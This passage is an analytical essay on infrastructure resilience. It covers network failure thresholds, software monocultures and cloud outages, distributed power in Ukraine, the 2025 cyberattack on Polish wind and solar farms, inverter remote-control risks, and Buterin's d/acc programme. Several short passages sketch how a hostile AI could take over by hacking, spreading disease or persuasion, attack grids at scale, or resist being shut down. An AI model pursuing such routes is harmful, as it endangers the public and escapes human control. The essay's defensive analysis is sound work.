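In a random network with a mean degree of 4, κ is 5 and the threshold is 0.75, so the network holds together until it has lost three-quarters of its nodes at random. Hubs raise κ sharply because it depends on the square of each node's degree. With a κ of 50, the network could lose 98% of its nodes at random before it fell apart. The formula assumes that the links are otherwise random. A square grid with the same mean degree of 4 breaks up after losing about 41% of its nodes, because its links reach only the nearest neighbours.

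The hubs make κ large, so an attacker who removes them first reduces κ. The table shows how much this lowers the breaking point.

| Network | Share lost at random before it breaks up | Share lost if the best-connected go first |
|---|---|---|
| Random network, mean degree 4 | 75% | about 36% |
| Scale-free network, mean degree 4 | no clear threshold | 18% |
| Map of the internet | holds together at high losses | 3% |
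| Sample of the World Wide Web | holds together at high losses | 6.7% |

The figures for the random network come from the formula and from the same reasoning applied to the nodes that remain after an attack. The others come from Albert and colleagues. For an attack on their scale-free model, this reasoning gives about 17%, close to the 18% in their simulation. They also report that the random network breaks up at 28% even when the losses are random, which conflicts with the formula and is probably a mistake. Removing a fraction *f* of the nodes at random leaves a smaller random network with a mean degree of 4(1 − *f*), which keeps a large cluster until the mean degree falls to one, at 75% removed.

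Food webs show a similar gap between random and targeted losses. *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, a later review, reports that they fragment after losing about 95% of their species at random, but after losing only about 20% if the most connected species are removed first.

The map of the internet had 6,209 nodes, so the 3% figure amounts to fewer than 200 of them. Each node was a whole network, such as a telephone company's, with equipment in many buildings. Bombing nearly 200 of these networks would be a huge undertaking, but taking over the software that controls them might not be. The map is more than 25 years old, and Yoo notes that large content companies have since built extensive networks of their own, so 3% is not an estimate for today's internet.

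### When every machine has the same flaw

Even the targeted attacks in these models remove nodes one at a time, and the loss of one does not cause the loss of another. Baran recognised the importance of this assumption in an earlier paper, *On Distributed Communications Networks* (1962), where he wrote that adding more elements can bring exponential benefits, but only if disturbances affect each one more or less independently. Bombs roughly meet this condition, since a bomb that destroys one station does not harm another 500 miles away. A software flaw shared by many computers violates it, because the flaw can make them all fail together, which is called a common-mode failure. The danger is greatest in a software monoculture, a population of computers that nearly all run the same program.

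The Slammer worm showed how fast such a failure can spread. A worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, and Slammer did this through a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server database software. Moore, Paxson, Savage and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that on 25 January 2003 the number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. The worm reached more than 90% of the vulnerable machines within ten minutes and infected at least 75,000. At the initial rate, it would have infected 75,000 machines in less than two and a half minutes, but its own traffic clogged network links and slowed its spread. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its traffic alone disrupted cash machines and led airlines to cancel flights.

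The infected machines belonged to many owners in many countries, so they were both distributed and decentralised, but neither property protected them. The internet's ability to deliver a message from any machine to any other helped the worm spread. The same ability would make it hard to stop an AI system by shutting the internet down. By the timing condition, the defenders had lost before the attack began, because ten minutes was too short for people to organise a response. Machines were safe if their owners had installed a fix that Microsoft had published six months earlier.

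Security software can itself be the shared component. On 19 July 2024 the American security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update. According to *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* (2026), the update crashed more than 8 million Windows computers and cost between $400 million and $1.5 billion. The computers belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and other organisations that had little in common except their security supplier. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the computers crashed every time they started, and technicians had to repair them by hand.

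The fault arrived through the kind of channel that normally delivers repairs. A supplier needs deep access to its customers' machines to protect them, and anyone who took over that supplier could misuse that access. The broadcast architecture has the same weakness, because many scattered machines trust one source of instructions.

### How rerouting made an outage worse

Two events in 2026 show the difference between physical damage and a shared flaw. In March, drones struck several Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the strikes damaged buildings and cut off power, but the outage did not spread worldwide. Customers moved their work to other Amazon data centres, much as Baran would have hoped.

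A software defect at Microsoft disrupted email around the world from 16:20 UTC on 12 November to 16:10 the next day, according to the company's times in IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage*. The defect caused no physical damage, and Microsoft found no sign of an attack. The outage affected government agencies in several countries. British police forces could not receive some online crime reports, and a financial company in Taiwan confirmed trades by fax.

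iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage* describes how it happened. The defect was in the gateway servers that handle traffic for Microsoft's email service, and it could make them stop responding under heavy load. Microsoft had introduced it in July, in an update meant to fix something else. The update ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, and the company's tests missed the defect because they concentrated on less powerful machines, where it was milder. About 15 hours before the outage, traffic from Teams, Microsoft's chat and meeting service, moved onto the same gateway from a separate one. Nearly 14% of the gateway's capacity was already out of service. When traffic in the United States reached its daily peak, servers began to fail.

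Microsoft's systems then sent traffic around the failed servers, as Kurzweil praised the internet for doing, and this overloaded the servers that were still working. If 14% of servers are out, each remaining server has to carry about 16% more traffic than usual, and if half are out, it has to carry twice as much. In less than two hours, more than 80% of the gateway's servers had stopped responding. Barriers between regions should have contained the failure, but a separate fault stopped them from working. When engineers restored servers, the waiting traffic immediately overwhelmed them again.

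The formula for network failure would not have predicted this, because it includes the number of connections but not how much traffic each can carry. Baran designed his stations to hold back new traffic to limit congestion. Microsoft's plans have a similar aim. According to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026), the company intends to change how it redistributes traffic, divide the gateway's capacity into partitions and shrink the zones that can fail together.

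Central control can also cause a widespread failure without any overload. Haranas describes an incident in February at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. A clean-up program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove every route in one of the company's services. It withdrew about 1,100 blocks of internet addresses, roughly a quarter of those in the service, before engineers stopped it. Cloudflare's machines are distributed across the world, but this gave no protection once the faulty instruction reached them.

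Such outages may be getting more common. Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026) cites a count by Control Plane, a cloud software company, of 62 major outages at four large providers since January 2020, 18 of them between January and 10 November 2026. Better record-keeping could explain part of the rise.

Most of these failures were accidents, and a deliberate attack on a shared flaw could be worse. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) explains that the conditions behind the November outage were normally harmless, even in combination, and dangerous only because of the defect. They took more than three months to coincide by chance. An attacker who knew about the defect could have waited for a busy day and added traffic of their own.

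### Diversity of software and suppliers

The usual answer to a monoculture is diversity. If organisations use different programs from different suppliers, one flaw cannot bring all of them down. Diversity also makes a well-connected layout useful again. Suppose an attacker finds a flaw that disables all of one supplier's equipment in a random network with a mean degree of 4. If that supplier provides all the equipment, the whole network fails regardless of its layout. If two suppliers each provide half the equipment, scattered at random, the attacker disables half the nodes, well short of the 75% threshold. About 80% of the surviving nodes, or 40% of the original network, remain connected to one another. With three suppliers providing a third each, about 61% of the original network remains connected.

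It matters where each supplier's equipment goes. If one company makes the equipment for all the hubs, a single flaw in it has the same effect as a targeted attack on the hubs. A country could be exposed in this way even if ten suppliers shared its market evenly.

The recent failures provide some evidence that diversity limits disruption. CrowdStrike's faulty update did not affect Mac or Linux computers. iTnews reports that in the Microsoft outage, Teams and several other services recovered before email because they could move off the faulty gateway and email could not. *Microsoft restores service to Outlook and Teams after global outage* reports that the failure "somewhat spared" organisations that ran Microsoft's products on their own servers.

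However, running one's own servers is not generally safer. In March 2021 attackers exploited flaws in Microsoft's email software to break into tens of thousands of servers that organisations ran themselves, while customers of Microsoft's cloud email service were not affected. In 2026 cloud customers suffered most. A country that uses both arrangements will probably be hit more often than one that uses only the better one, but it is less likely to lose all its email at once.

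Diversity is expensive for those who run the systems, because they have to train staff on several products, make the products work together and install security fixes for each. Switching is also expensive, so some analysts doubted that the Microsoft outage would drive many customers to rivals. Each buyer also has a reason to choose the most popular product, since it usually works with what others use and has the most people trained on it. As with other kinds of resilience, buyers are likely to leave the expense to others.

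Spare capacity costs money. If two suppliers share the work equally and each must be able to take over from the other, neither can normally use more than half its capacity. With five suppliers, each can use 80%, but there are five products to maintain. The Microsoft outage shows the risk of switching to a system with a hidden weakness. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) reports that the company kept two "independent and heterogeneous" gateways so that services could switch between them. One such switch put the extra load on the gateway with the defect.

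Diversity can also make it easier to steal information. A hospital that keeps copies of its patient records on two different systems is more likely to have a working copy after an attack, but a thief can get the records by breaking into either one. Diversity is therefore a better defence for services that must keep running, such as communications and electricity, than for secrets.

The protection from diversity also depends on whether different products have different flaws. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, had 27 programs written separately to the same specification and ran each through a million tests. Programs failed together on the same test far more often than they would have if their errors had been independent, partly because different programmers made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the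 problem. Today's products may have even more in common, since programmers at rival companies often use the same free software components. Buyers can check for shared components more easily than for shared mistakes. Evidence from accidental failures is also a poor guide to how well diversity protects against an attacker who deliberately looks for flaws in every major product, which AI is making easier.

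## Distributed electricity supply

Kurzweil wrote in *The Singularity Is Near* that the small fuel cells and solar panels he favoured "would not be subject to disaster or disruption". Ukraine's experience partly supports this claim, as its small generators have survived Russian missiles and drones far better than its large power stations. But in Poland, a single cyberattack hit at least 30 scattered wind and solar farms on the same day.

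### The case in *Brittle Power*

The American energy analysts Amory and Hunter Lovins had made a fuller case two decades before Kurzweil in *Brittle Power* (1982), which grew out of a study for the Pentagon. They argued that the US energy system was prone to sudden, massive failures because it relied on a few large plants, long power lines and pipelines. A short paper from RMI, the research institute they founded, distinguishes reliability from resilience. Engineers can make a system reliable by calculating how often a transformer will break and buying spares to match. The system also has to be resilient, which means coping with unpredicted shocks whose probability engineers cannot calculate, such as a guerrilla attack or a failure that everyone thinks impossible until it happens.

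The Lovinses first proposed using less energy, since a battery lasts twice as long in a building that needs half the power. They also wanted many small and varied sources that could share power through the grid but run without it. Their best example comes from the 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States. An engineer in Holyoke, Massachusetts, saw the failure coming, cut the city off from the grid and ran it on a local gas turbine. By the Lovinses' account, the city avoided enough losses in four hours to cover the cost of the turbine.

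In their *Preface to the 2001 Edition of Brittle Power*, Lovins and Lovins (2001) complained that little had changed in 20 years, and little of that for the better. The reviewer in Reason's *Fracturing the Soft-Tech Fix* objected that *Brittle Power* treated energy as a collective national decision with one right answer, when buyers in a market could decide for themselves. That warning is fair, because a government that made everyone install the same small generator would create a new shared weakness. But buyers left to themselves are likely to underspend on resilience, in electricity as in software.

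### How a grid fails

A grid stores very little electricity, so generators have to produce almost exactly what customers use at every moment. In Europe they spin in step, producing a current that alternates 50 times a second (50 hertz, or Hz). If a power station suddenly stops, the others make up the missing power from the energy of their own spinning parts, which slows them down and lowers the frequency.

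The frequency at first falls by 50 × *P* / (2*E*) hertz (Hz) per second, where *P* is the missing power and *E* is the energy stored in the spinning machines. If the running generators have a total capacity of 300 gigawatts (GW) and each stores enough energy to supply its full output for five seconds, *E* is 1,500 gigawatt-seconds. A loss of 3 GW, about the output of two very large nuclear reactors, then makes the frequency fall by 0.05 Hz per second.

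European rules require the continental grid to survive a sudden loss of 3 GW, with its fastest reserves running fully within 30 seconds. If 3 GW of reserves came on at a steady rate over that time, the frequency in this example would bottom out at 49.25 Hz. That is close to 49 Hz, where automatic equipment starts cutting off some customers to keep supplying the rest. With the same reserves, a loss of 6 GW would bring the frequency down to 49 Hz in about 11 seconds. If the frequency keeps falling, power stations eventually disconnect to protect their machinery, which deepens the shortage.

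Failures can also cascade through power lines. When one line disconnects, its power flows through others, which may overload and disconnect too, much as Microsoft's servers did when they took over the traffic of failed ones. Voltage can also run out of control. In the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal, ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, found that rising voltage made generators disconnect, which raised the voltage further. The collapse became unstoppable after only 2 to 3 GW of generation had disconnected. The 3 GW standard therefore does not guarantee that every region will keep its power, although the rest of the continent did after the peninsula separated from it.

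### Islanding and microgrids

Islanding means separating part of a grid from the rest and running it alone, as the engineer did in Holyoke. A microgrid is a local group of generators, batteries and customers that can operate this way. It needs a switch to isolate it from the main grid, a source that can set the frequency by itself, and a way to keep local demand within local supply. The switch also protects repair crews, who might otherwise touch a live line they believed was dead.

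Most rooftop solar systems cannot supply power when the grid fails. Their inverters, the electronics that turn the panels' output into alternating current, follow the grid's frequency and switch off when it disappears. A street full of solar roofs can therefore lose power even on a sunny day. To have electricity during an outage, a household needs an inverter that can work without the grid, a switch to disconnect the house from it, and usually a battery.

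A local system may be able to run only the most important equipment. For example, a clinic that uses 20 kilowatts around the clock needs 480 kilowatt-hours a day. On a typical December day in Kyiv, 100 kilowatts of solar panels might produce about 100 kilowatt-hours, a fifth of that. If the staff kept only 4 kilowatts of vital equipment running, the panels would just about cover it, provided a battery stored enough for the night. The clinic would still need a diesel generator to get through several dark days in a row. Heating is harder because it takes a lot of energy in winter, when solar panels produce least.

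Small generators can also help end a blackout. Many large power stations need electricity from outside before they can start, so engineers begin with plants that can start unaided and then reconnect the others step by step. In *Energy System Resilience*, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, cites the British project Distributed ReStart as a demonstration that local generators can restart a grid.

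### Ukraine's small generators

Before Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, Ukraine had about 38 GW of power stations that could adjust their output on demand. The IEA estimates that this capacity fell to 19 GW within a year and to 12 GW after the attacks of spring 2024. In mid-January 2026 demand reached 18 GW while the system could supply only about 11 GW, and some areas, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day.

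Ukraine responded by building small plants, mostly gas-fired units that often supply heat as well as electricity. The Ministry of Energy's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in 2025* (2026) reports that 0.76 gigawatts (GW) of gas-fired capacity was added that year. By early September 2026 the ministry counted 1.8 GW in operation and planned another 0.8 GW by the end of the year. Control is also fairly decentralised, since the ministry reported in February that private investors had built nearly 60% of the capacity then in place. The ministry's totals for different dates are slightly inconsistent, so they are best treated as approximate.

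The best evidence for dispersal comes from Ukraine, where the IEA reports that attacks have damaged or destroyed more than half of centralised generating capacity but only 7% of distributed capacity. Small units are harder to find, especially new ones that do not appear on the Soviet-era maps Russia inherited. Workers can also replace a broken solar panel or battery without shutting down the rest.

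That comparison probably exaggerates how tough small generators are. Russia chose its targets, and large power stations were more valuable. Many of the small units are also new, so they have had less time to be hit. If Russia ran out of large targets, it might put more effort into finding small ones.

A rough calculation suggests that an attacker's main difficulty is finding the small generators. In July 2026 the ministry listed 247 units under construction with a combined capacity of 532 MW, a little over 2 MW each. At that size, matching a 1,000 MW power station would take more than 460 units, and the 1.8 GW in operation would amount to about 835. Russia used some 50,000 drones against Ukraine's energy system in 2025, according to figures the IEA cites, or about 60 for every unit. Air defences stop many drones, but Russia clearly has enough to attack every unit it can locate. A capable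 AI might find many of them by combining satellite images, planning records and customs data, so secrecy may protect small generators less in future.

The gas-fired units are spread across many sites and owners, but they also share a fuel supply, so most will stop if the gas network fails. The IEA records continuous attacks on Ukraine's gas infrastructure in spring 2025. Wind and solar plants avoid this common-mode failure but depend on the weather.

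### What small generators kept running

Local supply has worked best for limited tasks. In the Vinnytsia region, a utility and a small hydropower company created five microgrids that can supply nearby settlements during a complete blackout. Kharkiv, close to the front line, used heat pumps, mobile boilers and small heat and power units to keep buildings warm in the winter of 2025–26 after its central systems failed. The IEA judges that Kharkiv was better prepared than Kyiv, where more than 5,500 residential buildings lost heat in January.

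The programme is still far too small to replace the grid, as its 1.8 GW of gas-fired units could meet only a tenth of January's peak demand. DiXi Group, a Ukrainian research organisation, forecasts electricity shortages in the winter of 2026–27 under every scenario it considered, according to UA.News' *Analysts say Ukraine will face an electricity shortage this winter*. The shortfall in the worst hours would be 2.57 GW in mild weather without major new damage, and 6.67 GW in severe cold with new damage.

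Solar panels and batteries give Ukraine's hospitals only partial protection from blackouts. The IEA describes solar power keeping a children's hospital in Vinnytsia running through blackouts. The Ukrainian news agency UNIAN (2026), summarising an article in *Foreign Policy*, reports that fewer than half of the country's health facilities have panels and batteries, and that none can run fully without the grid, even for a few hours. Both accounts may be true if the children's hospital powers only selected equipment this way. UNIAN also quotes Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, a former head of the national grid company, who called the distributed generation programme "in effect a failure" because of its slow delivery. He still thinks a system of small plants and storage would be dozens of times harder to find and destroy, though he now runs a company that develops such infrastructure.

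Small generators also need local power lines unless they are next to their customers. In Interfax-Ukraine's *Energy Resilience Ukraine 2026 Ranking to Identify Leaders in Distributed Generation*, Ukrainian MP Serhii Nahorniak warns that electricity from distributed plants will not reach consumers without investment in the grid. He adds that investors prefer the safer west of the country, while the worst shortages are east of the Dnipro river.

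Dispersal only partly explains Ukraine's survival. Researchers at Green Deal Ukraina attribute the grid's continued operation to physical protection, rapid repairs, spare equipment and the efforts of its workers, according to UA.News' *Russia has carried out nearly 5,800 attacks on Ukraine's power grid*. The IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025) calls air defence the best protection for energy infrastructure. Small generators have reduced the harm from attacks that get through, but Ukraine still needs active defence to stop as many as it can.

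### The attack on Poland's wind and solar farms

On 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and freezing weather, attackers tried to sabotage several parts of Poland's energy system through computer networks. CERT Polska, a national team that responds to computer attacks, described most of the damage a month later in its *Energy Sector Incident Report*. In August 2026, its *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* disclosed an attack on another plant.

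| Target | Damage | Effect on supply |
|---|---|---|
| At least 30 wind and solar farms | Grid operators lost contact with the farms and could not control them remotely | None; the farms kept generating |
| Heat and power plant with almost 500,000 customers | Security software blocked an attempt to wipe the plant's data | No reported loss |
| Smaller plant that heats the homes of 50,000 people | A steam turbine and a water treatment system shut down | Short outage; heating continued |

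The attackers also hit a manufacturing company. Their access to the wind and solar farms created a risk of interrupted generation, but CERT Polska concluded that Poland's grid would have remained stable even if all 30 farms had stopped generating.

This result supports small power plants in one respect, since the country could cope with losing 30 of them. It also shows that being hundreds of kilometres apart did little to protect them. Many of the farms used the same makes of control equipment with the factory-set passwords still in place, so attackers who could disable the equipment at one farm could disable it at others. Different passwords protected some control computers better than distance did. The attackers tried to get into these machines, failed, and left them undamaged.

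The remedies are mostly basic. Operators can give each site its own passwords, require a second proof of identity for remote access, and set equipment to accept only updates that the manufacturer has signed. The grid operators already required a restricted type of link to the farms, which made it harder for an intruder to move from a farm into the operators' networks. At the smaller heat and power plant, CERT Polska traced the attack to a private mobile network that let connected devices communicate freely with one another. It found this setting to be common in Poland, but operators can block such traffic.

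The attackers in both countries were people. Russia's armed forces bombarded Ukraine. The Hacker News (2026) reports that CERT Polska linked the Polish attack to a unit of Russia's security service, the FSB, while the security companies ESET and Dragos blamed a different group. The attackers in Poland had automated some of the damage, but only crudely. When the automation failed on one device, it did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network. A capable AI would probably have tried something else, and it could have attacked far more sites at once.

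The defenders of the large plant also had months to detect the intrusion. Signs of intruders had appeared as early as March 2025, nine months before the attempt to wipe the plant's data. An AI that needed only days to prepare would leave defenders much less time to notice it.

### A power station made of rooftops

Thirty farms were too few to threaten Poland's grid, but a manufacturer may have remote access to hundreds of thousands of rooftop systems. Many inverters connect to their manufacturer's servers so that owners can monitor them and the company can update their software. At 5 kilowatts each, 600,000 rooftop systems add up to 3 GW, the loss that the continental grid must be able to withstand. Switching them all off at once would have about the same effect as shutting down two very large reactors. The attack would have to come in daylight, and if the panels were producing half their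 maximum output, it would take 1.2 million systems to cause the same loss.

In a 2025 report for SolarPower Europe, the solar industry's trade association, the consultancy DNV found that more than a dozen manufacturers each controlled significantly more than 3 GW of installed inverters. The same year, the security company Forescout reported 46 new flaws in products from three leading manufacturers, in research it called SUN:DOWN. It estimated that control of 4.5 GW, less than 2% of the about 270 GW of solar power installed in Europe, would be enough to push the European grid's frequency down to 49 Hz.

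Forescout, which told the manufacturers about the flaws so that they could fix them, showed that such an attack was plausible but not that anyone had carried one out. However, Reuters reported in May 2025 that somebody in China had remotely disabled solar inverters in the United States and elsewhere the previous November, which led to a commercial dispute between two suppliers, Deye and Sol-Ark. Reuters could not establish how many inverters stopped working, but the episode showed that the owners did not fully control the panels on their own roofs.

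Inverters can also fail together without any remote command. German rules once made small solar systems disconnect as soon as the grid frequency rose above 50.2 Hz. This was harmless while solar power was rare, but by 2011 many gigawatts could have disconnected at once. From 2012, Germany had more than 300,000 systems adjusted so that they would not all disconnect at the same time.

### Making scattered power independent

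Vendor diversity reduces the damage from one compromised company, but it cannot by itself solve the inverter problem. If half of Europe's 270 GW were producing power, limiting each vendor to 3 GW of that 135 GW would require at least 45 vendors of equal size, with no important software in common. Such a market is hard to imagine because large manufacturers can usually make equipment more cheaply.

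Local control helps more because it makes the vendor's size matter less. An inverter could send performance data to its manufacturer but reject any outside command to switch off. Lithuania moved towards this in 2024 with a law to block remote control of solar, wind and battery installations above 100 kilowatts by suppliers from countries it considers a threat, including China. A 5-kilowatt rooftop system falls far below that threshold, but enough of them together pose the same danger as a solar farm.

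Grid operators sometimes have good reason to want remote control, because on a bright spring day rooftop panels may produce more than customers can use and somebody has to reduce their output. Delaying routine commands is a compromise. If each of the 600,000 inverters waited for a random time of up to an hour before carrying out a command, a false command would remove 3 GW at about 50 MW a minute, and operators would have time to notice and start other plants. The delay would have to sit in a separate component that no remote update could change, or an attacker could remove it.

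The ability to run offline matters most when these protections fail. A house that can disconnect from the grid and use its own battery keeps some power through a blackout, whether the cause is a missile, a storm or a hostile AI. This strongly supports the solar panels and batteries that Buterin also favours, but only if they work without the manufacturer's servers. An owner can check this fairly easily by disconnecting the house from the grid and the internet for a day. The test is much riskier for a hospital, which would need to arrange backup power first.

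## Vitalik Buterin's programme of decentralised defence

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) called his programme d/acc. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential, and the name plays on e/acc, or effective accelerationism, a movement that wants to speed up technology in general. Home solar panels and batteries are a small part of what Buterin wants people to build.

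Kurzweil recommended distributed technology mainly because of terrorism and accidents, but Buterin also intends it as a defence against AI. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) writes that an AI could take over the world by hacking computers, releasing a plague, or persuading people to trust it or to distrust one another. He wants a defence ready for each of these three routes.

### Four kinds of defence

Buterin first separates the physical world from the digital one. He divides physical threats by size, and digital threats by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is.

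| Domain | Threat | Some of Buterin's examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Invasion, or the loss of supplies after a war or disaster | Local food and power; satellite internet |
| Biological | Natural and engineered disease | Clean indoor air; early detection; fast vaccines |
| Cyber | Attackers everyone recognises as hostile, such as thieves who break into accounts | Secure chips in phones; browsers that isolate programs |
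| Information | Falsehoods, where people may disagree about who is lying | Community Notes; prediction markets |

Buterin's physical examples are mostly about surviving when supplies fail. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he asked for "the Starlink of electricity", meaning independent solar power for every home and village. Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, has helped keep Ukraine connected during the war. It is distributed but not decentralised, because one company controls all the satellites. In July 2025 a software fault cut off customers around the world for about two and a half hours.

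For cyber defence, Buterin puts much of his hope in zero-knowledge proofs, which let people prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. For example, someone could prove that they hold a valid passport from a certain country without revealing who they are. A website could then allow one account per person and keep out large numbers of fake users without learning anyone's name.

Community Notes, his favourite information defence, lets users of the social network X attach corrections to posts. A simple vote would favour the larger political camp, so the algorithm looks for notes that opposing camps both like. It models each rating roughly as the user's general tendency to rate notes as helpful, plus the note's helpfulness, plus the user's political leaning multiplied by the note's. This product is positive for users who share the note's leaning and negative for those who oppose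 it, so it can explain approval from one camp but not from both. A note therefore gets a high helpfulness score only if both camps like it.

Buterin looked through the highest-scoring notes and found many plain factual corrections. He also acknowledged complaints that notes on the war in Gaza appeared a day late, after people had formed their opinions, and that Russian accounts were voting notes down in large numbers. A capable AI could go further by running thousands of accounts that pose as members of opposing camps for months and then agree on a falsehood.

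### Why he wants defence to be easy

Buterin thinks free societies do best where defence is easy. Switzerland's mountains helped it survive with most power in its cantons, while people on the open steppes of Eurasia had to conquer or be conquered. He argues that people who can protect themselves have less need for a powerful protector. Secure software reduces the pressure to invade everyone's privacy to catch hackers, and fast vaccines reduce the pressure to punish people who spread a disease.

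This reasoning is more convincing than the history. Japan is also hard to invade, yet the Tokugawa shoguns, a line of military rulers, governed it for more than 250 years. Castles made defence easier too, but they protected lords from their peasants as well as from their king. Easy defence tends to protect whoever already holds power in a place, so its effect on freedom depends on who owns the defences. Buterin seems to recognise this, since he says he does not want the kind of defence that feudal lords had in their castles.

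He therefore insists on all three parts of the programme and explains what goes wrong without each. Spreading powerful tools widely without favouring defensive ones might prevent a dictatorship for a while. But if attacking remains easy, people live in constant danger until someone offers to protect them and takes over permanently. Spreading tools this way also does nothing to stop AI systems from gaining power over humanity as a whole.

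Centralised defence at its most extreme resembles the world of universal monitoring imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Buterin argues that centralised defence fails when the central authority is itself the source of danger, and his main example is Covid. He notes that government-funded research may have caused the pandemic, and complains that the World Health Organization took years to acknowledge that the virus spreads through the air. Scientists still dispute the origin of the virus. The rapid development of vaccines, which Buterin calls a huge success, also weakens his argument, because governments paid for much of it.

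Buterin opposes giving up acceleration because, he argues, delay does enormous harm and whoever secretly breaks the rules gets ahead. He accepts that restraint sometimes works, as it has so far in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons, but doubts that it can work forever.

### Protection from airborne disease

Airborne disease shows how the parts of d/acc are meant to work together. Buterin imagines an outbreak in 2042, after monitoring of sewage and social media has helped stop two earlier ones. Within a day of scientists sequencing the new virus, a software update lets pocket air testers recognise it. Filters keep indoor air fairly clean, and hospitals expect to have instructions for making a vaccine within weeks. About 60% of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they test positive, and the outbreak is over in two months.

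Some of this equipment already exists, but its measured effects are more modest than the story suggests. Peccia and colleagues (2020) tracked the coronavirus in sewage sludge in New Haven, Connecticut. The sludge measurements were six to eight days ahead of test results by publication date, but at most two days ahead by the date people were tested, so most of the advantage came from slow reporting. The researchers also knew which virus to look for, and Buterin accepts that detecting an unfamiliar one is significantly harder.

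Clean air is the passive part of the plan. In a well-mixed room, the amount of airborne virus levels off at the rate people breathe it out divided by the rate it is removed. Increasing the supply of clean air from one roomful an hour to six cuts that amount by 83%. Buterin hopes to reduce the average time a particle stays in the air from an hour to a minute, which would take 60 roomfuls an hour. A classroom of 200 cubic metres would need 12,000 cubic metres of clean air an hour, or about 24 purifiers supplying 500 each.

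Germicidal light could do this with less noise. Far-UVC lamps produce ultraviolet light that damages microbes but hardly penetrates human skin. In a room-sized test chamber, Eadie and colleagues (2022) found that five such lamps reduced airborne bacteria by 98%, equivalent to adding 184 roomfuls of clean air an hour. The lamps also create some ozone, so the room still needs ventilation.

Removing a given proportion of germs from the air does not reduce illness by the same proportion. Shoubridge and colleagues (2025) put germicidal ultraviolet lamps in the shared areas of four Australian care homes. They found no clear reduction in respiratory infections in their main comparison, although there were about 12% fewer in a second analysis. The lamps could not protect residents in their bedrooms, and even treating a room's air well does little to prevent infection between two people talking face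 to face.

A very infectious virus makes the problem harder. In the standard model, a person who breathes in an average of *D* infectious doses has a 1 − e^(−*D*) chance of catching the disease. At three doses the chance is 95%. Halving the virus in the air halves the doses, but the chance falls only to 78%. To halve the chance of infection, the filters would have to remove almost 80% of the virus.

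Current testers also fall short of those in the story. Puthussery and colleagues (2023) built a monitor that can detect the coronavirus in room air in five minutes, but it relies on a molecule that binds to that virus. Detecting a new virus would require a new molecule, which a software update can't provide. Quick tests for people are cheap and widely available, but a Cochrane review by Dinnes and colleagues (2022) found that they detected only 55% of Covid infections in people without symptoms. The tests more easily miss people with little virus in their noses, who are probably less infectious, so testing may prevent more transmission than this figure suggests.

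Imperfect measures can still stop an outbreak when they work together. An outbreak shrinks if its reproduction number, the average number of people each case infects, is below one. Suppose the number starts at 3 and air treatment halves transmission. Suppose also that 60% of people follow a protocol that removes 70% of the transmission they would otherwise cause. The protocol removes 0.6 × 0.7, or 42%, of what is left, so the new reproduction number is:

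3 × 0.5 × 0.58 = 0.87

At this rate, 100 cases would lead to about 670 more before the outbreak died out. If the reproduction number starts at 6, the same measures reduce it to 1.74 and the outbreak still grows, but more slowly, which leaves more time to develop a vaccine. Starting from 100 cases, the fifth round of infections would add about 1,600 cases, compared with almost 780,000 without the measures.

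The result depends heavily on how well the air treatment works. If it reduced transmission by only 12%, as in the care homes, an outbreak with an initial reproduction number of 3 would still grow, with a reproduction number of 1.53. The result also depends on where people follow the protocol. In a town where nobody did, the reproduction number would be 1.5 even with the better air treatment, and the disease would keep spreading.

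In the interview, Buterin also considered a much worse virus, with a reproduction number of 18 and a death rate of 45%. He guessed that clean air could bring the reproduction number down to 9 or less. The same protocol would then reduce it from 9 to 5.2, and vaccines and stricter precautions would still have to lower it a great deal further.

### If AI arrives before the defences

The objection Buterin found most compelling is that there may not be time to build all this. Critics from the AI safety community told him that human-level AI might be three years away and superintelligence another three. He reported this in January 2025, so on their timetable superintelligence would arrive around 2031, more than a decade before his story takes place.

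Suppose air treatment prevents 80% of transmission in buildings that have it, and owners install it in another 5% of buildings each year. After six years it would cover about 30% of buildings and, if transmission were spread evenly among them, reduce total transmission by 24%. With the same protocol as before, an outbreak's reproduction number would fall from 3 to 1.32, so the outbreak would still grow.

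Buterin accepts much of the objection, although he later disputed the scenario *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence arrives within a few years. In his 2025 essay, he considers what regulation he would support if AI risk were high and the danger perhaps five years away. He is wary of rules that depend on current technology, such as SB 1047, a proposed California law that covered models costing more than $100 million to train. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for what Buterin puts at $6 million. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of an AI disaster.

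Buterin's first choice is legal liability, which makes people pay for harm they cause. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does. Holding them liable would also encourage companies to sell tools that stay under their users' control. But many users could never pay for a catastrophe, so he would also hold liable the companies that develop AI or offer it as a service.

He then suggests extending liability to the owners or operators of any equipment that an AI takes over and uses to cause a catastrophe. Suppose a hospital has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that an AI will use its computers in an attack costing £50 million. Its expected liability is £50,000 a year, so security measures that remove the risk for less than that are worth buying. The rule would encourage owners to secure their equipment, and a court would only need to know whose machines took part in an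 attack, which is often easier to establish than who directed it.

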